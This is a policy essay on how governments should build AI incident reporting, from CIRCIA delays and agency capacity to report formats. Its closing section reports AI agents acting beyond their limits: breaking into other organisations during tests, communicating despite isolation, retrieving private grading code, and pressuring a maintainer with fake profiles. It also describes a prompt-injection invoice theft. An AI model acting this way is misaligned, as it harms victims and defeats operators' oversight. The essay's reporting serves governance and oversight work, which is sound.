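If security reporting were easy in general, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) should have gone smoothly. President Biden signed it in March 2022. It requires companies in sectors such as energy, banking and health care to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The duties take effect only once CISA issues a final rule, and it has missed one date after another:

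| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | CIRCIA becomes law |
| April 2024 | CISA publishes its proposed rule |
| August 2025 | CISA moves its target for the final rule to May 2026 |
| October 2025 | CISA misses the deadline that Congress set for the final rule |
| May 2026 | CISA misses its own target |
| July 2026 | The government sets a new target of September 2026 |
| 1 October 2026 | The final rule goes to the White House for review |

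Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported the August 2025 delay of the final rule to 2026, and Poireault's *US* (2026) gives the later target dates. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule was still at the White House on 10 November. More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

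Some of the delay came from a lapse in funding for CISA's department rather than from opposition. The lapse forced CISA to postpone public meetings on the rule planned for March and April 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). It held them in June (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

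Industry's objections account for much of the rest. The law firm Wiley Rein lists them in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies said that the proposed rule covered too many of them, that its broad definition of an incident would flood CISA with trivial reports, that it did little to align with other reporting rules, and that it demanded sensitive information from victims. A security executive whom Poireault interviewed put the number of affected organisations at about 316,000.

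Some of the objectors had supported CIRCIA in Congress. In February 2025 SIFMA (2025), which represents securities firms, and three other financial trade groups asked the administration to withdraw the proposed rule and write a new one. They had backed the law because it would replace a patchwork of requirements with one standard, but they expected the rule to make staff fill in forms about minor outages while still fighting off an attack. Their letter quotes members of Congress from both parties who thought that CISA had exceeded its instructions. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, also told a congressional hearing that the rule covered too many organisations, according to CyberScoop.

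These complaints about scope, paperwork and duplication would come up again with AI. Suppose people try prompt injection on a bank's customer service assistant a hundred times a day, and two attempts a month reveal another customer's balance. Even if the data were called "AI security-incident data," an agency would still have to decide whether the bank should report all the attempts, only the two successful ones, or nothing until someone loses money.

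McGregor could reply that CIRCIA is a poor comparison, because it is compulsory and covers a large part of the economy, while he praises programmes that begin as voluntary. That is fair, but it implies that much of the political ease he attributes to a security focus comes from being voluntary and small. A small voluntary programme for safety incidents might also meet little resistance. The House Science Committee's unanimous vote for H.R. 9333, which would cover both safety and security flaws, is modest evidence that it would.

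### AI bills in the states and in Congress

While CISA worked on its rule, California, New York and Illinois passed laws, despite White House opposition, that require developers to report the most serious AI incidents, most of which can happen without an attacker. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president had warned them not to. By then H.R. 9720, the federal bill that would have started with security vulnerabilities, had died more than a year earlier.

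The state laws count against McGregor's premise, but they are too narrow to refute it. No state has required AI companies in general to report ordinary accidents, which is the requirement McGregor expects to face the most opposition.

Congress passed very little AI legislation of any kind in 2026. On 16 September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to act after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In their letter, quoted in U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), they called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills. A day later Saxena counted eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer, none of which had reached the House floor. The House did pass a bill that week on how utilities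 should charge data centres for electricity.

The Senate was no quicker. In September it had three prominent AI proposals: a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of them to advance. By the end of the month, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only step Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

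After the elections, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. In *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, Wheatley (2026) found the Republican membership surprising given the White House's opposition to heavy regulation. George Whitesides of California, one of the three chairs, said the group wanted to refine bills and bring them to the floor. None of the eleven bills appears to have had a House vote by early December.

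Almost nothing passed, so this record is weak evidence about whether security or safety bills are easier to pass. But lawmakers' worries seem to have changed after McGregor wrote his post in June. Both the September letter and the new caucus cited AI agents that had attacked other companies' systems, and Whitesides spoke of "loss of control" alongside catastrophic misuse and threats to national security. Politicians responding to such events have no obvious reason to start by collecting only reports of attacks on AI systems.

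### Lawsuits over harm

McGregor attributes the resistance to liability, and companies do have reason to worry. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction and ordered them to pay damages. The parties to about two thousand other lawsuits were waiting for the result. The case closely resembles an AI safety incident because the harm came from the products themselves, with no hacker to share the blame.

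But the claimants won without any government database of social media harms. Lawyers can also use discovery to obtain the complaints and bug reports that AI companies already keep. Refusing to report to an agency therefore protects a company less than it might hope. A report adds the company's own account of the cause, in a place where a lawyer might find it. That risk is narrower than liability in general, and legislators can reduce it.

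California's lawsuit against OpenAI also complicates the argument that security reporting is politically easier. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Hugging Face had a reason to report the break-in because it was the victim, while OpenAI had a reason to stay quiet because its own agents were the attackers. Calling the event a security incident would not alone have made OpenAI's lawyers comfortable with reporting it.

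### Protecting the people who report

Congress dealt with similar fears when it wrote CIRCIA. The U.S. Code sets out the protections for companies that report, and these could be adapted to safety incidents. For example, they could cover a developer that tells a federal agency its companion chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm herself.

| Protection in CIRCIA | Effect on the chatbot report | What remains possible |
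|---|---|---|
| Nobody can sue over the filing of a required report | The family cannot sue the developer for telling the agency | The family can sue over the injury |
| Courts cannot admit the report, or documents created solely to prepare it, and claimants cannot obtain them through discovery | The family's lawyers cannot use the report or its drafts | They can demand the chat logs, engineers' emails and test results |
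| Public-records laws do not apply to the report | A journalist cannot request it | The family can tell the journalist what happened |
| Governments generally cannot regulate or penalise the company using information they obtained solely from the report | A state attorney general cannot build a case on it | The state can investigate a complaint from the family |

The family would be no worse off than if the developer had kept quiet, and the agency would learn of a danger to other users. CIRCIA also gives companies a reason to come forward early. If a company fails to report and CISA has to subpoena the information, CISA may pass it to prosecutors or regulators.

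These protections would only partly solve the problem that McGregor describes. An engineer who spends three weeks finding out why the chatbot behaved as it did first writes an analysis for colleagues, and someone drafts the report afterwards. CIRCIA does not protect that analysis, because the engineer did not write it solely for the agency. A cautious lawyer might still tell the engineer to keep the analysis short.

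American hospitals have broader protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets them prepare analyses of medical errors for approved outside organisations and generally keeps those analyses out of lawsuits. Patients' medical records remain available to claimants. Most medical errors involve no attacker, so the Act is at least one case in which Congress was willing to protect safety reports.

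Winning such protection for AI companies could be harder, because a company that reports a cyberattack is usually a victim. CIRCIA, for example, requires CISA to anonymise "the victim who reported the information". In the chatbot incident, the victim is the teenager, and parents and consumer groups might see a confidential report as a favour to the company that hurt her. Consumer Reports has already objected to the secrecy that NHTSA allows for crash descriptions. Legal protection could therefore reduce companies' resistance but provoke opposition from these groups.

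Companies may also overestimate how much reporting could hurt them. McGregor advises their lawyers that incident reporting is the most effective way to show that AI products are getting safer. In court, a developer with five years of reports could use them to show that it had found a fault early and that the fault had become rarer, instead of asking the jury to take its word.

### Passing a law and getting reports

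Support for a reporting law does not guarantee that companies will report under it. Financial groups, for example, backed CIRCIA and then opposed the rule to implement it. They wanted a single national standard, and they agreed to it before they knew how many incidents they would have to report.

Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in voluntary information sharing during the year the 2015 law went without a long-term renewal, although the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations new to sharing. This is weak evidence about how much legal protection matters, because short extensions kept the law in force for much of that year. Companies could also hope that Congress would later protect what they shared during the autumn 2025 lapse, since one of Peters's bills would have covered it retroactively. Still, his account suggests that experienced members of a sharing network keep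 sharing partly out of habit and trust.

Most AI companies do not yet have that habit. They would be more like the newcomers Daniel worried about, and their reports would often contain information more sensitive than the address of a criminal's server. To explain how someone got past a model's safeguards, a developer may have to describe the safeguards. Current law would protect the developer from a lawsuit for sharing a threat indicator, but not from the embarrassment of a leak or the loss of a customer.

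A government can also require companies to report, as NHTSA does with crashes, even though many could lead to lawsuits. But nobody has comparable power to demand reports of attacks on AI systems from companies in general. Under a voluntary security programme, a developer whose model had just leaked its customers' data might still decide that telling the government wasn't worth the trouble.

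## Whether security agencies can take on safety reports

McGregor proposes that governments add safety incidents once they have the institutional capacity. This makes sense only if much of what an agency builds to handle reports of attacks also works for reports of accidents. Wei and Heim note that in other industries, incident reporting began with safety and was later adapted for security. One kind of system can therefore grow out of the other, but there is little experience of going from security to safety.

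### What each stage needs

An agency needs staff, expertise, legal authority, a data format and the trust of the people who report. Some of these carry over from security to safety much better than others.

| | Reports of attacks | Reports of accidents | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Analysts who can trace an attack and alert developers | More analysts if accidents are more common, and people to deal with the public | Intake and case tracking |
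| Expertise | Cybersecurity and AI | AI, plus medicine, psychology, engineering or law, depending on the harm | Knowledge of how AI systems work |
| Legal authority | Existing protection for sharing technical clues to attacks | New protection for accounts of harm, and perhaps a duty to report | Very little |
| Data format | The weakness, the method of attack and who else is exposed | Who was harmed, how and how badly | A common core of fields |
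| Trust | Companies and researchers expect the agency to keep secrets | Companies, employees and the public expect it to act on reports without punishing honest ones | A good reputation with companies |

Legal authority is probably the hardest thing to transfer, because Congress might have to pass another law before an agency could give accident reports the same protections that CIRCIA gives cyberattack reports.

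Expertise is also a problem, because judging severity is difficult even in software security, which has a standard scoring method. The Department of Commerce OIG's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that when two specialists rated each of 69 software vulnerabilities, their ratings were identical for only 8. NIST replied that its own analysts receive several months of training and that it double-checks all scores. But AI accidents have no comparable standard. An analyst might have to decide whether a chatbot that deepened one user's depression did more harm than one that gave 300 people bad tax advice, and experience with software bugs would not help much.

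### What goes into a report

The data format is easier to reuse. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the OECD format that Bieringer and colleagues found inadequate for reporting attacks. It has 29 fields, chosen from 88 in four existing sources. Ten of them appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 added useful details. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, information about the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

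The four sources were a scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor of AI news, and its portal for product recalls. None was a list of security vulnerabilities, which may explain why the format works poorly for security analysts.

In their OECD post, Grosse and McGregor write that analysts lack information they need to deal with an attack, including how easily someone could repeat it, how widely the method is known, and which other products share the weakness. In one case, invoices were stolen through an AI email assistant that obeyed instructions hidden in white text. A security report on the theft would have to add these details.

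| Subject | OECD format | What a security report on the invoice theft would add |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Title and description, both mandatory | The hidden text and the thief's steps |
| The AI system's role | Mandatory, with options such as "direct cause" and "failure to act" | The weakness that let the thief deceive the assistant |
| The harm | Severity and type mandatory; losses and injuries optional | Nothing |
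| The product | Name, version and developer optional | Other assistants with the same weakness |
| How to repeat it | Optional | How much skill the trick requires |
| Who knows about it | No field | Whether other thieves are already using it |
| The response | Optional account of action taken | Whether a fix exists and when the details can become public |

Even where the OECD format has a suitable field, it may be optional, so a report need not name the product or its developer.

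Grosse and McGregor suggest two ways to accommodate both kinds of report. One is to keep the OECD fields as a shared core and add a security extension that is mandatory only for security incidents. The other is to flag security incidents and handle them through a parallel process that remains compatible with the core. They would also accept explicitly excluding security from the OECD format, but they prefer to build on the international agreement behind it.

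A government that planned to collect safety incidents later could use the shared core from the start. In the first stage, everyone would complete both the core and the security extension. In the second stage, people reporting accidents would complete only the core. Including the core from the start would add little work, since it has seven mandatory fields and a security analyst needs most of that information anyway.

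If the agency instead designed a form only for attacks, the form might record the hidden text in the email but not how much money the company lost. The agency could struggle to compare attacks with accidents once it collected both. Perset and colleagues warn that aligning different reporting formats afterwards would be costly and inefficient. They are writing about differences between countries, but an agency with two incompatible forms would have a similar problem.

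### When to keep a report secret

Even with a shared form, agencies still have to decide when to publish the reports. Coordinated disclosure would suit the invoice theft, because other thieves could copy the hidden text.

The same secrecy could endanger patients if a chatbot recommends harmful doses when users misspell the name of a medicine. If the developer takes six weeks to correct the fault and the agency stays silent, patients will keep asking the chatbot about doses in the meantime. A public warning would let them ask a pharmacist instead, and other developers could check their own chatbots for the same fault.

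It may also be unclear when a safety problem has been fixed. Wei and Heim point out that developers can patch some security problems, whereas AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to correct in the model itself. A developer might only reduce the chatbot's dangerous answers from one in 2,000 to one in 5,000. An agency that waited for a complete fix might never warn anyone. This difference between safety and security is smaller for AI than for ordinary software, because attacks on AI may also lack a reliable fix.

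An agency could often publish a warning without revealing the method. It could tell patients not to rely on the chatbot for doses but withhold the misspelling in case someone was exploiting it deliberately. But staff would have to decide what to withhold case by case, often before they knew the cause. Officials who had spent five years handling only attacks might keep too much secret, so they would need new rules and training before they took reports of accidents.

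### What other industries needed

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their recommendations for AI address safety and rights incidents, so they are a useful guide to what a second stage would require.

In aviation, several bodies divide the work. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory power. Pilots and other workers can report less serious events to NASA's scheme.

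Suppose a pilot misreads a sign, starts to cross a runway and stops when another aircraft appears. Nobody is hurt, and only the pilot knows that the sign was confusing. The scheme's protections let the pilot report this to NASA with little fear of punishment. Other pilots may already have reported the same sign, and NASA can then alert people who can replace it. The scheme regularly produces such feedback on hazards, and it has uncovered information that was unavailable elsewhere.

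This success depended on the FAA consulting the industry early in the scheme's design and handing its administration entirely to NASA, as well as on a promise of confidentiality. The FAA also has at least eight voluntary programmes of its own for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, technicians and airport employees.

Overlapping reporting channels can fill each other's gaps. According to one study, the FAA received reports of an estimated 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources.

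Security agencies already share one of NASA's advantages, since NIST does not regulate AI companies. CISA also works mostly as a partner to industry, although CIRCIA will let it subpoena companies that fail to report serious cyber incidents. Wei and Heim say that regulators may avoid seeking reports that could make them look bad, which is less of a risk for an agency that doesn't oversee the industry.

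But a security agency would have to reach people it does not usually deal with. Reports of software vulnerabilities come largely from companies and security researchers. A nurse might be the first to notice that a medical AI system is giving wrong doses, and a parent might be the first to notice that a companion chatbot is harmful, but neither is likely to think of telling CISA. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that AI companies set up their own channels for users. A government could then collect reports from those companies, but it would again depend on their willingness to report problems with their own products.

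The agency would also need to welcome reports of near misses. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. Security staff are used to hearing about weaknesses before anyone exploits them, but an account of a near miss often includes the reporter's own mistake. A nurse who almost gave a patient a wrong dose that an AI system had recommended might not report it if the hospital could identify and discipline her.

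People also need evidence that reporting does some good. When the railway regulator copied aviation's scheme, few companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. An agency that keeps most of the reports it receives secret would have less evidence to show people that reporting helps.

Wei and Heim are unsure whether aviation's approach would work for AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details about their models. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes also depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. A security agency with several years of good relations with AI companies might handle both problems better than a new body, if it had also earned the trust of the companies' employees.

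### What a security channel catches in China

A security reporting system might cover some safety incidents without a second phase for safety. China's December 2023 draft rules on cybersecurity incidents, which later became binding, could cover an outage whether or not an attacker caused it.

A hospital that uses an AI system to calculate doses might have to report a cybersecurity incident if an attacker shut the system down. It might also have to report an equally serious outage caused by a faulty update, so cybersecurity reporting would catch some accidents. But if the system kept running and recommended the wrong doses for a month, the network would appear to be working normally and no data would be missing. A cybersecurity reporting rule would be unlikely to catch this failure, even though it could harm patients the most.

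China has separate rules for harmful content. According to Wei and Heim, its August 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to create channels for users to report problems. Providers must also report "illegal content" to the government. If a companion chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm herself, her parents could complain to the company, but the company would have to tell the government only if the chatbot's messages counted as illegal. The hospital's wrong doses might not count as either a cybersecurity incident or illegal content.

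An American security agency could expect similar results. A broad definition of a security incident would bring in reports of accidents that look like cyberattacks, such as crashes and data leaks. The agency would have to ask explicitly for reports of AI systems that run smoothly but give harmful answers.

### The state of the security agencies

McGregor's plan relies on the institutions that already collect security data, but these have struggled for almost three years. In February 2024, the contract for the analysts who add details to NVD entries lapsed, and the work nearly stopped. The Department of Commerce OIG found that NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor would not be eligible for the renewal. NIST had no new contract until May 2024, and the new analysts were not fully trained until November. CISA had also withdrawn its funding, which was nearly $3.8 million in fiscal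 year 2023, about half of the NVD's budget.

NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That required processing about 6,200 vulnerabilities a month, but the inspector general found that NIST had never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. NIST had no strategic plan for the database and had assigned some of the analysts' time to other tasks.

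In April 2026, NIST began prioritising certain entries. It moved backlogged entries from before March to "Not Scheduled" and said it would consider them as resources allowed. It did this after a year in which it analysed nearly 42,000 vulnerabilities, 45% more than in any earlier year.

The number of new vulnerabilities has since risen far beyond that. By mid-November, the tracking site CVE.ICU's count for 2026 was more than double its 2025 total of 48,150, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. Monthly disclosures more than doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported by Greig (2026), in *Google*. A large part of the increase comes from people using AI to search for flaws. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD to cope with this kind of research (Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

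In 2025, it seemed that the US government might stop paying for the CVE list. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, describes a last-minute reprieve and notes that many experts criticised the programme as a single point of failure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*, CISA extended MITRE's contract by 11 months, which secured funding until March 2026. The list has continued since then, and CISA has looked at ways to diversify the list's funding.

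CISA has also lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since President Trump took office, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. The agency planned to hire about 300 people. In September, roughly 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Even if all 300 arrived, they would replace less than a third of those who left. The agency is also busy with other work, including the CIRCIA rule and a new structure for coordinating with industry, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*.

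NIST depends on contractors for the NVD, so it does not have a large permanent team that could move to AI incidents.

Cooperation between the two agencies has also been poor. When the NVD fell behind, CISA started a programme to add much of the same information to CVE entries. Both agencies used the same contractor but did not coordinate, and between May 2024 and December 2025 they duplicated at least 21,000 tasks, costing NIST about $200,000. NIST has agreed to work with CISA to prevent further duplication. Its lawyers objected, however, that the inspector general had ignored NIST's legal duties and the effect of AI on the number of vulnerabilities.

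Despite these failures, either agency might still handle AI incidents well. The security company VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of known vulnerabilities, so a channel for incidents might receive far fewer reports than the NVD. The backlog also began with a late contract and lost funding, which better management could have prevented. But a government that starts with security because the institutions already exist should expect to spend money repairing them before they can take on anything else.

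### An illustration of the workload

The following calculation uses assumed numbers, not forecasts, to show how staffing could grow as an agency added reports of safety incidents and near misses. It assumes that each employee can spend 1,500 hours a year on reports and costs $250,000, the cost the Congressional Budget Office used for H.R. 9720.

| | Security incidents | Safety incidents | Safety near misses |
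|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Hours to read and sort each report | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports needing full analysis | 200 | 500 | 400 |
| Hours per full analysis | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Total hours per year | 5,000 | 30,000 | 28,000 |
| Staff needed | About 3 | 20 | About 19 |
| Annual staff cost | $0.8 million | $5 million | $4.7 million |

The figure for safety incidents is close to the number of crash reports NHTSA expects each year, and the figure for near misses is close to the yearly average for NASA's aviation scheme. The full system would need about 42 people and cost $10.5 million a year, near the bottom of the range Croxton and colleagues estimated for their national hub.

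The time needed for each report is harder to estimate. NIST's duplicated tasks cost just under $10 each, which would pay for about six minutes' work at $100 an hour. But the analysts were adding standard details to vulnerabilities that others had already described publicly. An investigator trying to find out why a chatbot gave a dangerous answer might have to get the conversation from a family, request logs from the developer and consult a doctor. In this illustration, a full analysis is therefore assumed to take twice as many hours for a safety report as for a security report.

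AI tools could reduce the time needed to read and sort reports, but they may not make the judgements more consistent. The inspector general's team tried an AI model on its severity ratings and found about as much disagreement as among the specialists.

The result depends heavily on which events count. If only 250 of the safety reports needed full analysis, the agency could handle safety incidents with about 13 people instead of 20. The number of security reports could also be far higher. A bank that had to report a hundred attempted prompt injections a day would file 36,500 reports a year, and reading each for an hour would take 24 people.

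Based on the numbers in the table, an agency could run the first stage well with three analysts and still need to hire 20 more people before it accepted its first safety report. Several years of practice would help it train them, but Congress would have to provide the money.

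## When an AI system acts outside its instructions

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The victims had to deal with intrusions that no person had ordered. A government that planned to collect reports of security incidents first and safety incidents later would have to decide which phase should cover such cases.

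### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

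Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

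The UK's AI Security Institute revealed another case on 4 August, which the Office of Rep. Casar described in a letter to Anthropic. During a cybersecurity test, an agent running on an Anthropic model reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake online profiles and used them to pressure the person who monitored the project. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini also hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.

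For Hugging Face, the break-in was a security incident. Its staff had to remove the intruders and find out what they had reached. OpenAI, by contrast, needed to know why its own agents had done something nobody had asked for. It called the case a "significant security incident", according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. In September, however, it introduced a framework for reporting "AI misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what a developer intends, and disclosed six more incidents, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*.

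In the Hugging Face case, AI agents attacked a company's computers. Strictly speaking, this was not an AI security incident, because nobody had attacked, exploited or deceived an AI system. If a government had followed McGregor's advice exactly, the first stage of its reporting system might therefore not have covered the case. Hugging Face could have reported an intrusion through CISA's ordinary channel for cyberattacks, but it could not have explained why the agents attacked.

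Laws that start with the most severe incidents worked little better. California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta found that no such case had clearly met the definition in the state laws by the end of November. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had a duty to report the attack, since it caused no death, injury or other harm listed in the EU's definition. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

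### What the agencies count as a control incident

Three federal agencies named this type of event on 16 October: NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Companies that deploy such agents can also use them. The document calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

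A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. These limits can be explicit, such as a ban on using the internet, or implicit. An incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and does not have to affect anyone outside the company.

The agencies classify an event as a control incident if an AI system is the source of the problem, and as a cybersecurity incident if the target is a computer system or information. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But an agent can cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without permission.

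"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If someone used prompt injection to take over an agent, or secretly trained it to misbehave when given a signal, the agencies would treat its actions as instructed and would not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident. The attacker test therefore still applies, but it now separates two types of report that security agencies want to receive.

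The distinction between an attack and a control incident can still be hard to apply. Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills sends $40,000 to an unfamiliar account. If a thief had hidden instructions in an invoice, this would be an attack. If the agent had misread its task and created a new supplier account without permission, it would be a control incident. The company might notice the missing money on Monday but not find the hidden text until the following week.

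Anthropic's break-ins raise a different difficulty, because a developer could argue that a model in a hacking test did roughly what its instructions required, and that the engineers who left it connected to the internet made the real mistake. The agencies seem to have anticipated this, because their examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error. A report could then record both the engineers' mistake and the model's reckless actions.

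The agencies also define a control near miss, an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The internet connection would probably have qualified as a near miss if an Anthropic engineer had noticed it before any model used it.

An event can be a control incident without causing harm, so the category covers events that many other reporting systems would class as near misses or ignore. On 19 July, for example, five OpenAI agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *AI #195*. This could be a control incident even if nobody outside OpenAI had noticed any effect.

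When it announced the document, the NSA (2026) described control incidents more narrowly, as involving actions "with real-world impacts" that are outside the user's intent. Its three examples are unsanctioned network activity, moving sensitive data and breaking into systems. A company that relied on this description might not report an agent that escaped its test environment and then did nothing, although the joint definition could cover the escape.

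### What a developer should do afterwards

Under the last three practices, which cover reporting, a developer should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the document creates channels for sharing information with NIST, the NSA and CISA about control incidents and near misses. Under the document, developers should also keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the agents.

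Developers should also set up a way for outsiders to report problems to them, because the victim may notice first. A security team that sees an unfamiliar program in its network could alert the developer, if it can tell whose agent is responsible.

One break-in could then produce two reports, a cyberattack report from the victim and a control incident report from the developer. Neither would be complete, because the victim knows what the intruders reached and the developer has the agents' logs and instructions. An agency would need to recognise that both describe the same event, which is why the Secure AI Act would have given all reports of an event one identifier. If separate offices handled cyberattacks and control incidents without sharing case numbers, the government might count one event twice and fail to learn why it happened.

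The agencies ask developers to set their own criteria for scoring severity and list a shared one as future work. Until there is a common approach, two developers could give very different scores to the same escape from a test environment.

### Occurrence, detection and notification

Anthropic disclosed two episodes in October. In the first, it had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

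According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October. That was about five months after the first application and more than five weeks after the last. These dates alone do not show whether Anthropic was slow to notice or slow to tell anyone.

In the other, clearer episode, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected it in late September and informed the police in early October. The police complained that detecting and reporting the incident took about two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about it. A law requiring companies to report incidents within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by days at most.

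In Australia, the problem was how OpenAI notified the government. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. A short reporting deadline and a designated government contact would have helped.

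| Delay | Example | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Between the event and its detection | The false police tip, which Anthropic missed for about two months | Better logs, and people or programs that check them |
| Between detection and notification | The Medicare breach, which OpenAI kept to itself for a month | A deadline, a named contact and permission to send an incomplete report |

A reporting duty that starts at detection can reward poor monitoring, because a company that never checks its logs has nothing to report. In a follow-up letter about the break-ins, the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular, a company involved in the tests, had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, whether they had collected logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Two of the agencies' ten practices deal with monitoring agents and checking that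 the monitors work. For cases like the police tip, these practices may help more than a faster deadline.

### The White House's demand

The visa applications also led the White House to act. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but it specified no penalties and did not say how it would enforce the demand. It also has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

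Press accounts differ on what companies had to disclose. Aydogan refers to "security incidents", while Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the demand as covering any "rogue behavior" by the companies' products. The visa applications did not compromise any system, so a demand limited to security incidents in the usual sense might not have covered the case that prompted it.

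"Immediately" is also unclear. A developer could start counting when an employee first sees an odd entry in a log, when an engineer confirms what the agent did, or when a lawyer decides that the event qualifies. The laws in New York and Illinois avoid this problem by defining when their 72 hours begin.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules.

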